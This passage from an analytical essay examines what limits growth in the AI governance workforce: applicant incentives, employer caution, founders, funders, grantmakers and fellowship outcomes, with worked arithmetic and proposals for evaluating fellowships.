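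The other main example is a professional with a 10% chance of success. He would otherwise earn £16,000, values the intangible benefits at £10,000 and would spend three hours applying, at £60 an hour. Applying for an ordinary fellowship place is worth 0.1 × £1,500 + £10 − £180 = −£20 to him, so he should not apply unless his chance is above 11% or the form is shorter. With these numbers, a demanding application deters someone five times as likely to succeed as the undergraduate, so employers who complain that experienced people don't apply may be partly responsible.

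A reader objected that many applicants are choosing between applications, not between applying and free time. Applying for jobs with better odds also teaches people more, because they learn from interviews but not from form rejections, and a long run of rejections is demoralising. Pivotal replied that people can include most of this in the value they put on an hour. That is fair, but a discouraged person may find it hard to judge how much weight to give another rejection.

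The calculator also leaves out how applying affects everyone else, which Pivotal acknowledges in passing. If the number of places is fixed, the undergraduate who wins one takes it from another applicant. A 3.5% acceptance rate means about 29 applications per place, and at two to four hours each, applicants spend a total of 57 to 114 hours for every place filled. Each person may be right to apply even though the field would lose little if half of them didn't.

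### The defence of caution

Employers have good reasons to hire carefully. A weak recruit takes time from supervisors who have little to spare, and the organisation may have to repeat the search. A small policy organisation also risks its reputation. If it depends on the trust of a dozen officials, one careless briefing could make them stop returning its calls.

Suppose a good hire adds *B* to what the organisation achieves and a bad hire subtracts *L*. If the alternative is to leave the job empty, hiring someone is worthwhile when the chance that they are suitable exceeds *L*/(*B* + *L*). If a bad hire does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the employer should be at least 75% confident. In the example of the 670 applications, the employer is only 66% confident after two stages, so a third is justified. If the harm and the benefit are equal, 50% is enough and the employer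 should stop after two.

The calculation leaves out the effect of delay. An employer who takes eight months to fill a job instead of three loses five months of work, which matters more to people who expect advanced AI soon. A recruiter with experience in financial services, commenting on the 2026 study, wrote that firms there accept some bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving posts open. Such firms can probably move a disappointing recruit to another team or end the contract without much damage, but an institute with two supervisors has fewer options.

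Some professionals in the study contrasted this caution with the field's willingness to take risks in grantmaking. The comparison is not quite fair, since a grantmaker can largely leave a disappointing grantee alone until the money runs out, while a manager has to deal with a disappointing employee every day. But employers can also limit the harm from a disappointing hire by offering fixed-term contracts, as the Future of Humanity Institute did, though people with families and secure jobs will be less willing to accept them.

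### Sharing candidates, better references and short trials

The easiest reform would be for employers to share what they have learned about candidates. After two stages of the search for a special projects manager, the employer has a list of about 19 people, two-thirds of whom are suitable, and needs only one. Another organisation with a similar vacancy could start with the rest of that list instead of reading hundreds of new applications.

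*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that training programmes could keep a shared database of promising candidates they rejected, or let those who narrowly missed out skip the first round at other programmes. Many application forms already ask for permission to pass on a candidate's details, and Zurek thinks programmes could use this permission more.

This has worked at least once. A commenter on the 2019 account applied for a job at Open Philanthropy. It hired someone else but, with permission, referred the commenter to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre invited the commenter to an event and later offered them a job after a paid trial of a week and a half. Open Philanthropy also tried to match some of its strongest unsuccessful applicants from 2018 with other employers, but when Muehlhauser wrote his account it was too early to say how many had found jobs.

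The US government once did this on a much larger scale. According to one of the professionals in the 2026 study, the former Presidential Management Fellowship gave graduates of any subject a single national assessment in writing, analysis and communication. Federal agencies recognised the result, and those who passed had two paid years to see whether the work suited them. But those agencies all belonged to one employer, whereas AI governance organisations look for different things. A candidate whom a think tank rejects for weak research might be ideal for an advocacy group. A shared list could also spread one employer's mistakes to all the others, so sharing the names of promising candidates would be safer than sharing the names of poor ones.

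Some employers told MATS Research that they wanted structured evaluations from fellowship mentors, covering qualities such as research judgement, speed, communication and independence. These could make a reference useful to employers who have never met the mentor. No results are available yet, and mentors who want their fellows to find jobs may well exaggerate their praise, as professors do in reference letters. It would help if employers could see how each mentor had rated previous fellows and how well those fellows had later performed. A career civil servant would still have no mentor to evaluate her unless she left her job for a fellowship.

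Some MATS interviewees proposed four-week trials used only for selection, which they thought could assess four or five times as many candidates as the current three-month fellowships. Only three such trials fit into twelve weeks, so the estimate seems to assume larger groups as well. Others said that even three months was often too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

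Four weeks also seems too short a trial for open-ended research, since Open Philanthropy usually needed eight. Its trial group found the programme more stressful than the organisers had expected, and the organisers learned little about people from some of the tasks. A month may well be enough for a job with clear tasks, such as running a fellowship or managing contracts. Even then, someone has to supervise the trial, and a person with a mortgage and a permanent job may not be able to take a month off for the chance of a new one.

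Finding out which of these methods works would not be expensive. An employer could keep every candidate's scores from each stage, compare them with how its recruits were doing a year later, and drop the stages whose scores did not predict performance. To learn about the people it turned away, it could offer a few short paid contracts to applicants who had narrowly failed a stage. If they did as well as those who had passed, the employer would know it had been rejecting people it could have used.

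## The case that there are too few organisations and funders

On this view, capable people cannot contribute because too few people start organisations and too few funders are able to back them. Even an employer that could identify every suitable applicant could hire only as many as it had posts for. If existing institutes can add only a few posts a year, much of the field's growth has to come from new ones, which need founders and, because most are nonprofits, funders.

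### Kidd's argument for more founders

Ryan Kidd of MATS argues for this view in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He admits that he has a conflict of interest, since he is a founder himself, and less evidence than he would like. His figures come from MATS, so they mainly describe technical research.

Kidd reports that applications from would-be mentors are growing by 50% a year and applications from trainees even faster, but that the number of working researchers is growing by only 25%. He wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 25% a year, it would become about six times larger. Growing tenfold would require 33% a year, and growing a hundredfold would require 78%. He concludes that adding one recruit at a time is too slow, and that the field needs people who create places for others.

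He thinks AI safety discourages such people, partly because, as Zurek also observes, it rewards research more than leadership. He also thinks people who worry about catastrophes tend to be cautious and theoretical, which makes founding a company unattractive to them. Grantmakers, he says, have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. He would like funders to explicitly invite proposals for new organisations, and career advisers to treat founding as a career in its own right. He also wants more attention for incubators, which help people turn an idea into an organisation.

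One of Kidd's figures complicates the case that supervision is the limit. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for its winter 2026 programme. If some of the mentors it rejected could have supervised well, another programme could have used them. But MATS may have rejected them because they weren't good enough, and Kidd does not say how many could have supervised well.

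A commenter also argued that when someone takes a job at an existing institute, their contribution is the difference between their work and that of the next-best applicant. But if nobody else would have founded an organisation, its founder can take some credit for every job in it.

### What the critics said

The first person to reply to Kidd at length agreed that more people should found organisations but thought his reasons were weak. They argued that anyone who just wants the field to grow can join a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can hire a great many people. This objection is stronger for technical research than for AI governance, where few employers are close to that size.

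Others worried about quality. A nonprofit that makes something nobody wants can carry on for years if its funders like it, whereas a company would lose its customers. According to one commenter in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, AI safety nonprofits get their main feedback from funders, AI companies and peers in the San Francisco Bay Area. A founder therefore needs unusually good judgement about which problems matter. In the same discussion, someone who helped with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 warned that the participant they had most clearly influenced left their job to make AI systems more capable at OpenAI. This commenter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm.

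Kidd thinks most new AI safety organisations are unlikely to do much damage, but he makes an exception for toxic advocacy groups. That exception matters in AI governance, where advocacy is a large part of the work. If a new group misleads a senator's staff, the staff may be less willing to meet the next group.

Another commenter recommended founding an organisation only after gaining some experience in the field, and struggled to think of any that had gone well without a highly experienced co-founder. Someone asked whether Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had started with one. If experience is usually necessary, the people best placed to found an institute are often already supervising newcomers at another.

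Nobody has shown that founders are scarce. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek guesses that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year, but she found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders and knew of no incubator that had reported one. She suspects the field could use more founders, though it may have enough of them and too little support. Founders usually need credibility to get into an incubator or win a first grant, and people tend to earn it through research jobs. A former ministry official who would run an excellent policy group may therefore never get a place or a grant. Incubators could help settle the question by publishing how many credible founders they turned away and how many places they left empty.

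### Plenty of money, mostly from one funder

There is far more money than there used to be. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, to AI work in 2026. That is about 84 times what GovAI spent in 2025. Much of it will go to technical research, but a lack of money overall probably isn't what keeps AI governance small.

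Particular organisations can still struggle to get funding. Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls it the biggest funder by far. The bulletin adds that Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications. A founder its staff have never heard of may have few other funders to approach.

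Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is only a partly independent alternative. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) records a grant of $15.2 million towards Longview's operating costs. The money Longview directs comes largely from other donors, so founders have a second set of people to persuade. But if Coefficient Giving stopped supporting Longview, founders might lose both sources of funding.

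Several kinds of policy work fall outside what the main funder will or can support. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving gives the example of some conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. A guide for donors, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024), lists two more:

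- Many think tanks outside the United States, probably more than 20, do not want to appear to be under the influence of an American organisation.
- Political campaigns cannot take money from foundations.

Money from a different donor can be worth more to a policy group than the same amount from its usual one. Coefficient Giving says that right-of-centre groups benefit from right-of-centre funders and European groups from European ones. Many of its grantees also want it to provide only a minority of their budget. If a group caps its main funder's share of its income at *c*, each dollar from other donors lets the group accept up to *c*/(1 − *c*) more dollars from the main funder. That is one dollar if the cap is half, or 50 cents if it is a third.

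Coefficient Giving estimates that the grants it recommends to other donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. It would like to attract more of these donors, so it has an interest in the estimate being high. But the reasons it gives are plausible, and they suggest that AI governance needs a wider variety of funders more than it needs more money overall.

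### A few dozen people decide on the grants

Grants also need people to investigate and recommend them. Julian Hazell, who used to make AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing this work for AI safety. He arrived at the figure quickly and had little confidence in it. The estimate covers technical research as well as governance, and nobody has published a separate count for governance.

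Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) argues that a shortage of grantmakers now limits the field. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hires one fewer, he writes, that money usually stays in an account for another year. It routinely finishes hiring rounds with fewer recruits than it planned. In 2021 Muehlhauser complained that nobody knew which goals were worth funding. By 2026 he could name several projects he wanted someone to start, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and new third-party auditors.

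Starting such projects takes much longer than reviewing applications. A grantmaker has to identify a gap, work out what kind of organisation would fill it, find a founder and help with the first hires. If, for illustration, a review takes 40 hours and creating an organisation takes 400, a grantmaker could review ten applications in the time it takes to create one organisation. Coefficient Giving faced this choice and closed its open call for AI governance proposals to give staff time to create new grantees. That may produce better organisations, but it makes funding harder to get for founders who already have a plan and don't know a grantmaker.

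*What's wrong with grantmaking?* points out that an open call rewards only people who can both think of a good project and run it. But when grantmakers think of the project themselves, they tend to look for founders among people they know. Coefficient Giving has tried to search more widely. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser advertised for recruiters whose only job would be to find founders. He later wrote that much of the foundation's success had come from people outside its immediate networks. He says this approach has worked very well, but he names no organisations that would let readers check this.

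Commenters on the 2026 post were sceptical that grantmakers were so scarce. One used McAleese's figures to estimate that about 1,400 people worked in AI safety, or 28 for each of 50 grantmakers, which didn't seem to the commenter like too few grantmakers. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the figure was probably too low, and that the relevant comparison was with people who *could* work in the field if they had funding. That is the right comparison, but nobody knows how many such people there are.

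Another commenter named five organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million. He noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions of dollars by hiring people for a month or two. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why good organisations might still lack money: they want other funders, their next project falls below the foundation's standard, or the foundation's staff have not had time to look at them again. Only the last reason is a shortage of grantmakers. It seems that funders could give existing organisations much more money without many more staff to assess them, but could not do the same for new organisations.

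The foundation has hiring problems similar to those of the institutes it funds. Muehlhauser extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. A rejected applicant later posted an email from Coefficient Giving saying that it had received more than 1,500 applications. When asked why the foundation did not hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser replied that it has a high standard, partly because managers' time is scarce. He also said that generalist grantmakers can come straight from university, but that the foundation can hire only so many of them before it needs more managers.

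Longview grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, which shows that a team can still expand quickly, although only six of the ten work on AI and the other four work on nuclear weapons. In June 2026 it was trying to hire one to three more, according to Longview's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026). Three more would increase the AI team it had at the start of the year by half, but that is still a small number of people for the field as a whole.

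### How GovAI grew

GovAI is a good example of what a governance institute needs in order to grow. It began at Oxford about ten years ago, when Flynn was complaining of a shortage of managers and administrators. Belonging to a university gives a new group a payroll and a reputation, but also makes it subject to the university's decisions, such as Oxford's hiring freeze at the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI's first full year as an independent organisation was 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these figures:

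| | Before | End of 2025 | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, including visitors | About 30 (start of 2025) | 40 | Six more in January 2026; room for up to 30 more over the coming years |
| Research team | 11 | 17 | Growth of 25 to 50% in 2026, or about four to eight people |
| Annual spending | About $6 million (2024) | $11.9 million | Not given |

The organisation's spending almost doubled, while its full-time staff grew by a third and its research team by about half. Spending grew faster partly because the organisation ran a larger fellowship programme and fitted out a London office, which was a one-off cost. But it also seems to take time to turn money into research posts.

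Much of the effort went into administration. GovAI appointed a new director of operations and names eleven other new operations staff, including two hiring specialists and a lawyer. Its total staff grew by only about ten, so some of these people must have replaced others or arrived after the end of the year. GovAI expects the larger operations team to make room for the further 30 staff, which fits the earlier argument that one good administrator can allow an institute to hire several researchers. It also gave longer-term posts to three former visiting scholars, who were much easier to judge than outsiders because GovAI had already seen their work.

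The report does not specify what limited GovAI in any given year. Administration and experienced staff seem to have mattered at least as much as grants, but grants might have mattered more to an institute that had failed to raise $11.9 million. GovAI's funders include both Coefficient Giving and Longview.

Other policy groups have grown inside larger institutions. Coefficient Giving has supported the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, as well as AI work at RAND and the Center for a New American Security, two established think tanks. A grant to an institution like these can create AI governance jobs without anyone founding a new organisation, provided the institution is willing to host them.

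### When a new organisation adds places

A new organisation may take experienced people from an old one. The hypothetical institute described earlier has three supervisors and hires nine people a year. If one supervisor leaves to found her own institute, her old employer can hire only six. In her first year she spends most of her time raising money and setting up a payroll, so she trains only one person, and the field takes in seven newcomers instead of nine. Once she can train three a year again, the field is back to nine, the same number as before she left.

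The result is better if she attracts supervisors who would never have joined her old employer. If two retired regulators come to work for her and can each train three people, the two institutes take in thirteen newcomers in the first year. The result is also better if the old institute, like some large organisations, had a cap on posts, in this case six. It would then hire six people with or without her, and everyone she trained would add to the total.

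Founders add the most positions when they bring in experience from outside the field or when existing employers cannot expand. A European think tank led by former Commission officials could bring in such experience. It might also raise money that an American-funded group could not, and hire people who would never move to London or Washington. A fifth institute in London that recruits from the other four would probably add very little in its first few years, unless it did something the others had neglected.

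Funders can quickly renew grants for longer, give good institutes more money, and pay for administrators, offices and higher salaries. Experienced founders and supervisors take longer to find, and a policy group's main donor can't buy it a reputation with officials or independence from that donor. MATS started with a grant of $250,000 in 2019, and its first group had five trainees and no permanent full-time staff. It took years to reach its current size of around 100 trainees at a time, and a much larger first grant would probably not have made that happen at once.

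## Do more fellowships lead to more people in post?

Some fellowships have added places quickly. This offers a way to test the four explanations, because each predicts a different result when entry places increase. According to GovAI's annual report, it hosted 81 fellows on its three-month programme in 2025, an increase of 125%, so it must have had about 36 the year before. The director's note in the same report gives the 2025 figure as 74.

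| Explanation | What should happen | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Too few supervisors | Graduates queue for supervised posts | People do several fellowships in a row, and a falling share reach permanent jobs |
| Too few suitable people | The skill gap narrows | Employers fill jobs that used to stay empty |
| Employers cannot tell whom to hire | Employers hire faster | Searches get shorter, and many recruits are former fellows |
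| Too few organisations and funders | Graduates found organisations, or leave if nobody will fund them | Former fellows run new institutes |

Some results would fit more than one explanation. A queue would also form if employers had enough supervisors but no money for posts. An employer might hire a former fellow quickly because she has learned something, or because someone the employer trusts has watched her work.

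### What a governance fellowship does

GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* describes a typical programme. Fellows spend three months in the London office with a £12,000 stipend. They explore the field for two weeks, then choose a research project with help from a supervisor, whom they meet weekly. They also attend seminars, question experts, comment on each other's unfinished work and discuss jobs with GovAI's staff.

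The seminars train the fellow, and the project gives her supervised practice she could not get from reading. After about ten meetings and a finished paper, her supervisor also knows far more about how she works than an interview panel would.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, runs a similar three-month programme. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, it begins with two weeks in Washington, after which fellows meet weekly with a mentor and a manager. More than half of the last cohort extended their stay by four to 12 weeks.

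Both programmes now have a track for people who prefer work other than research, which partly addresses Zurek's complaint that the field mostly trains researchers. In GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026), fellows work on projects proposed by GovAI or other employers. The UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed projects for summer 2026. Earlier fellows have managed policy engagement and written memos for policies still in development. An employer that proposes a project can see how a fellow handles its work before deciding whether to hire them.

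Horizon, an American organisation, gives employers even longer to assess fellows. Its fellowship offers one to two years of funding to work full-time in congressional offices, executive branch offices or think tanks in Washington (Horizon Fellowship, 2026).

It is unclear which part of a fellowship helps people most. MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni in late 2025 and received 123 responses. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Together, résumés, connections and references received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill.

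If governance fellows would answer the same way, fellowships may help mainly by making people easier to find and trust, which would fit the vetting explanation. But MATS mainly trains technical researchers, and it warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. People also can't easily tell why an employer chose them. A mentor may give a fellow a good reference because the fellow's skills improved.

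### How many people get in

The table below uses each programme's own figures. IAPS (2025) reports choosing 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants. Pivotal (2026), whose nine-week fellowship covers both technical and policy research, gives a typical acceptance rate but not the number of applicants. The best available count of Horizon Institute for Public Service fellows, more than 80 since 2022, comes from its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives figures for the whole programme and for each subject.

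| Programme | Applicants | Places | Acceptance rate | Mainly technical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2025 | 18,000 applications | 81 | 0.45% | No |
| IAPS, 2025 | More than 5,600 | 29 | About 0.5% | No |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, since 2022 | Not given | More than 80 | Not given | No |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | Not given | About 25 | Typically about 3% | Mixed |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% | Yes |
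| MATS, policy and strategy only | 445 | 17 offers | 3.8% | No |
| MATS, technical governance only | 373 | 20 offers | 5.4% | Partly |

The last two rows overlap with each other and with the technical subjects, because applicants could choose several subjects. Some of the 17 people in the policy row may have received offers to do technical work.

GovAI's figures show how little extra places can do for an applicant's chances. Its places more than doubled in 2025, but applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000. The acceptance rate went from about 0.37% to 0.45%, and the number of unsuccessful applications rose by more than 8,000. (GovAI gives the application figures in its account of the fellowship, but does not specify whether they include its other programmes.)

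These rates make the field look harder to get into than it is, since the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose 6,000 people each apply to four fellowships with 50 places each. Each fellowship accepts 0.8% of its applicants, but 200 of the 6,000 people, or 3.3%, get a place somewhere. GovAI also ran three cohorts in 2025, so the same person could have applied to it more than once.

Kidd reports that MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, to 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure is about 7% excluding people who did not finish the application. By summer 2026, the rate was slightly higher, at 5.7%.

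MATS's published figures give some idea of how many rejected applicants were suitable, which a low acceptance rate alone can't show. In 2026, mentors ranked 189 of the 2,203 applicants. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list. If everyone the mentors ranked was good enough, MATS could have filled 50% more places without lowering its standards.

It is harder to say what would have happened with ten times as many places, because mentors did not rank the remaining 2,014 applicants. Some of them may have been suitable. A scoring stage that relied on AI grading eliminated 1,187 of them before they could apply to a particular mentor, and a mentor with one place to fill has little reason to rank a tenth good candidate.

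Greater competition does not guarantee that fellows are better suited to the field's jobs either. In the discussion of Kidd's argument for more founders, one critic claimed that the typical MATS participant had been getting weaker for several cohorts, and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved, but acknowledged that mentors increasingly valued skill at running experiments over knowledge of strategy. So both could be right about the people they had met. The critic's complaint would be serious for AI strategy research, but a ministry might reasonably care more about whether a fellow can write a clear briefing.

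### Rejected mentors and empty places

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that MATS accepted only 27% of its would-be mentors for winter 2026, and that some governance fellowships left places empty. This suggests that supervisors are not the main limit. If they were, one would expect fellowships to accept nearly every competent mentor and fill all their places.

Good supervisors could still be scarce if most of the rejected mentors weren't good enough. MATS also chooses mentors partly to get a wide range of research, so it may turn down a good mentor in a crowded subject for a slightly weaker one in a neglected subject.

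MATS may also not have been short of mentors. It has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. Accepting more mentors would have left each with fewer fellows, unless MATS also found the money, desks and research managers to support more fellows. A shortage of those would be a limit on institutional capacity, though not specifically on supervision.

The most important difference may be between mentoring a fellow and supervising an employee. A senior researcher at a think tank can mentor a fellow for an hour a week for three months. A new employee may need several hours a week for a year or more, and her employer also has to pay her. So there may be plenty of people willing to mentor fellows but very few able to take on permanent staff. More fellowships would then produce the queue that the supervision view predicts. The 27% figure is good evidence that a shortage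 of mentors didn't limit MATS's growth, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs, especially in AI governance.

The empty places also have several possible explanations. Zurek suggests programmes may have struggled to find applicants who met basic requirements, which would support the view that suitable people are scarce. Her data were unpublished when she wrote this, so readers can't check how many places were empty or at which programmes.

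Pivotal offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts, which gives some indirect support to her suggestion. A programme that rejects about 97% of its applicants would be unlikely to pay this if it thought it already had more good ones than it could use. But the payment is small compared with the cost of a fellowship, so Pivotal may just hope to find a few slightly better people.

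Poor selection could also leave places empty. Imagine a fellowship with 45 places and 5,600 applicants, 200 of whom are suitable. If it has four stages and each passes 65% of the suitable people who reach it, only 200 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 36 get through all four. The fellowship leaves nine places empty, and its staff may conclude that suitable people are very rare when they have rejected 164 of them.

Another possibility is that a fellowship has too few mentors in some subjects and too few applicants in others. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027, depending on the quality and composition of the applicant pool, and its mentors have the final say on whether to work with someone. Suppose a fellowship has five mentors who study export controls on chips and one who studies the labour market, each with room for one fellow. If two suitable applicants want to study chips and 20 want to study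 the labour market, three places stay empty while the fellowship rejects 19 suitable people.

Places may also stay empty for more mundane reasons. IAPS cannot sponsor visas for its Washington track, and some people accept an offer elsewhere after a programme has filled its other places. Programmes could easily record why each place stayed empty. If the usual reason was that nobody passed the tests, a scarcity of talent or poor selection would be a likelier explanation than a lack of supervisors. A lack of supervisors would be likelier if most places stayed empty because no mentor worked on the applicant's subject.

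### Where graduates go

About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, which here include AI safety work outside governance. Fellows from 2025 have already gone to the UK AI Security Institute, to think tanks such as the Institute for Law and AI, and to Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI does not say how many went to each.

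The best-known figure for fellowships in general is higher. Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. A third of the profiles came from MATS, 118 from GovAI and only 12 from IAPS, so the figure combines technical and governance programmes.

Clay treats the figure as a rough indication. He produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement about what counted as AI safety, and later admitted that he had no formal definition. His sample also covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. As one commenter noted, people who have left the field have less reason to mention the fellowship. If only 40% of the missing alumni are still in the field, the true share would be between 53% and 60%.

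*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is similarly cautious. Zurek thinks the share for all such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes. GovAI's 60% is probably more useful for AI governance because it is more clearly defined, counting people who have a longer-term governance job after a year.

There is some evidence that fellows are queuing for posts. Clay found that 11% of the people in his sample went on to do another fellowship. The share was 10% for GovAI and 20% for ERA, another research fellowship, and he counted 13 people who went directly from one to the other. At Pivotal, about 90% of those who applied to extend their last fellowship succeeded, and extensions can last up to six months.

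But a second fellowship may be a sensible step rather than a sign of being stuck. One commenter compared it to an undergraduate doing several internships. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes a graduate who was later a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. If most graduates were waiting for a supervised post, far more than a tenth of them would probably do another fellowship, though some may be waiting in graduate school or temporary jobs instead.

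GovAI's expansion will provide a better test. Alumni who finished at least a year before the annual report must have started before the 2025 expansion, when cohorts were smaller. If 60% of the 36 or so fellows of 2024 got longer-term jobs, that would be about 22 people. If the number of such jobs stayed the same, about 22 of the 81 fellows of 2025 would get one, or 27%. If jobs grew in line with fellowships, about 49 would.

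GovAI recently built a database of what its alumni did next, so it could publish the share of each cohort that found jobs in the field. A sharp fall in that share would be strong evidence that something other than entry places limits the field. A steady 60% would be harder to interpret, because employers have been growing for other reasons and former fellows may be taking jobs that other people would have had. The test will become more demanding in 2026, when GovAI plans to host about 100 fellows.

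MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded an AI safety organisation, according to Zurek. Pivotal mentions "a handful" of founders among its 129 alumni and names three organisations, one of which, Catalyze Impact, now helps other people found their own. Most graduates don't become founders, but one founder could eventually create jobs for ten other people.

Horizon's figures need a different interpretation because Horizon pays for its fellows' placements, which have been at think tanks, in Congress and in the executive branch. A congressional office that accepts a free member of staff for a year has not created a job, and might never have hired anyone with its own money. Another advertisement, *Program Director, Talent*, gives the total placed as more than 100 rather than more than 80, without explaining the difference. Either total mainly shows how many people Horizon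 could afford to fund and persuade offices to host. Judging the lasting effect would require knowing how many fellows stay once the funding ends, which depends on how governments employ people after a placement.

### Why counting placements is not enough

Fellowships choose people who are already likely to succeed. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists 27 people, at least five of whom had been fellows or scholars at GovAI, MATS or Pivotal. One already worked on security governance at OpenAI, and another had spent more than a decade in the US government, including at the White House. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists an official from the UK AI Security Institute and another who helped set up its Australian counterpart.

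Many fellows will probably be working in AI governance a year after their fellowship, but some would have been anyway. The fellowship may still have helped them do better work or move to a more useful job. A placement count can't show how much difference the fellowship made, because an official who returns to her old job and an engineer who changes careers each add one to it.

A fellowship's effect on the number of people in post is the number of fellows who get jobs minus the number who would have got them without it. Suppose 60% of GovAI's 81 fellows get a longer-term job. If 50% of the 81 would have got one anyway, the fellowship is responsible for 81 × (0.6 − 0.5) ≈ 8 jobs. If only 20% would have, it is responsible for about 32. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many fellows would have got jobs anyway, so the same placement rate could mean a modest effect or a large one.

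For the marginal test, a funder has to compare fellowships with other uses of the money. IAPS pays fellows $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000. If one in four fellows enters the field because of the programme, stipends alone cost $72,000 to $96,000 for each additional person. If only one in ten does, stipends cost $180,000 to $240,000 per additional person, and a funder might do better to pay for a supervisor or a permanent post.

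Alumni surveys can't reliably show whether fellowships lead to more people in post, because someone who got a job after a fellowship can't observe what would have happened without it. MATS recognises this problem and treats its alumni survey as evidence of an upper bound on the programme's impact. Pivotal's fellows rate its quality at 8.8 out of 10, but Pivotal points out that such scores are easy to inflate and do not measure impact.

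A better method is to compare applicants just above and just below the admission line. Social scientists call this a regression discontinuity design. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The programme scores all its finalists and keeps the scores.
2. It admits people above a certain score, as usual.
3. A year or two later, researchers find out what everyone near the line is doing, including those the programme rejected.
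4. They compare the share in AI governance jobs on each side of the line.

Applicants who narrowly got into a fellowship should be very similar to those who narrowly missed out, so if their careers then differ, the fellowship is the most likely reason. This comparison would be unreliable if staff moved their favourites above the cutoff after seeing the scores. A lottery among the finalists nearest the cutoff would avoid that problem, and would hardly weaken the selection if the programme could barely tell those finalists apart.

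The 63 people on MATS's 2026 waiting list could serve as a comparison group, but one cohort would be too small. Suppose 80% of 60 people just above the admission cutoff end up in the field, compared with 65% of 60 people just below it. That 15-point difference could be due to chance, because the margin of error is about 16 points. With four such cohorts, or 240 people on each side, the margin falls to about eight points. Most governance fellowships are smaller than MATS, so several would have to pool their data to reach that size.

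Researchers would also have to allow for people who narrowly miss one fellowship and join another, or they would underestimate how useful fellowships are. Suppose a third of those below the line do so, and the other programmes are equally good. Only two-thirds of the comparison group then go without a fellowship, so a 15-point difference between the groups means that the effect of doing one rather than none is 15 ÷ (2/3) = 22.5 points.

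Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure the effect on applicants, not on the field. If a think tank has one job and hires a former fellow instead of an equally good outsider, the fellowship has helped her without adding anyone to the field. To find out whether more fellowships lead to more people in post, researchers would also have to measure how many jobs employers fill, how long this takes, and how many they leave empty.

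Programmes that expand in one city before another offer a chance to test this. GovAI ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and planned a larger one for summer 2026. Researchers could compare how quickly think tanks in Washington and Brussels filled junior AI policy jobs before and after those dates. The two cities differ in many other ways, and a change of political priorities in either could easily have a larger effect than a few dozen fellows. But if Washington employers filled no more jobs than before, and no faster, it would be hard to argue that a shortage of entry places had been holding them back.

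## What happens when governments and AI companies create posts?

Fellows eventually need an employer, and governments and AI companies can create jobs much faster than research institutes. GovAI hopes to have room for up to 30 more staff over the coming years, whereas the US government set out in October 2023 to hire hundreds of people to work on AI. Hiring by such large employers can test whether the field is short of jobs rather than people. If jobs are the shortage, capable people should fill the new ones and stay in them. If jobs with reasonable pay remain empty, suitable people are probably scarce, or employers can't recognise them.

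### The American hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order on AI began what his administration called the National AI Talent Surge. The officials who ran it reported their progress in the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). They counted "AI and AI-enabling roles" across the government, from data scientists to civil rights lawyers and recruiters. Only one of the surge's three aims was to help agencies write and enforce AI policy; the others were to use AI in public services and to support research. The count therefore includes many people outside AI governance, and the Task Force gives no separate figure for policy posts.

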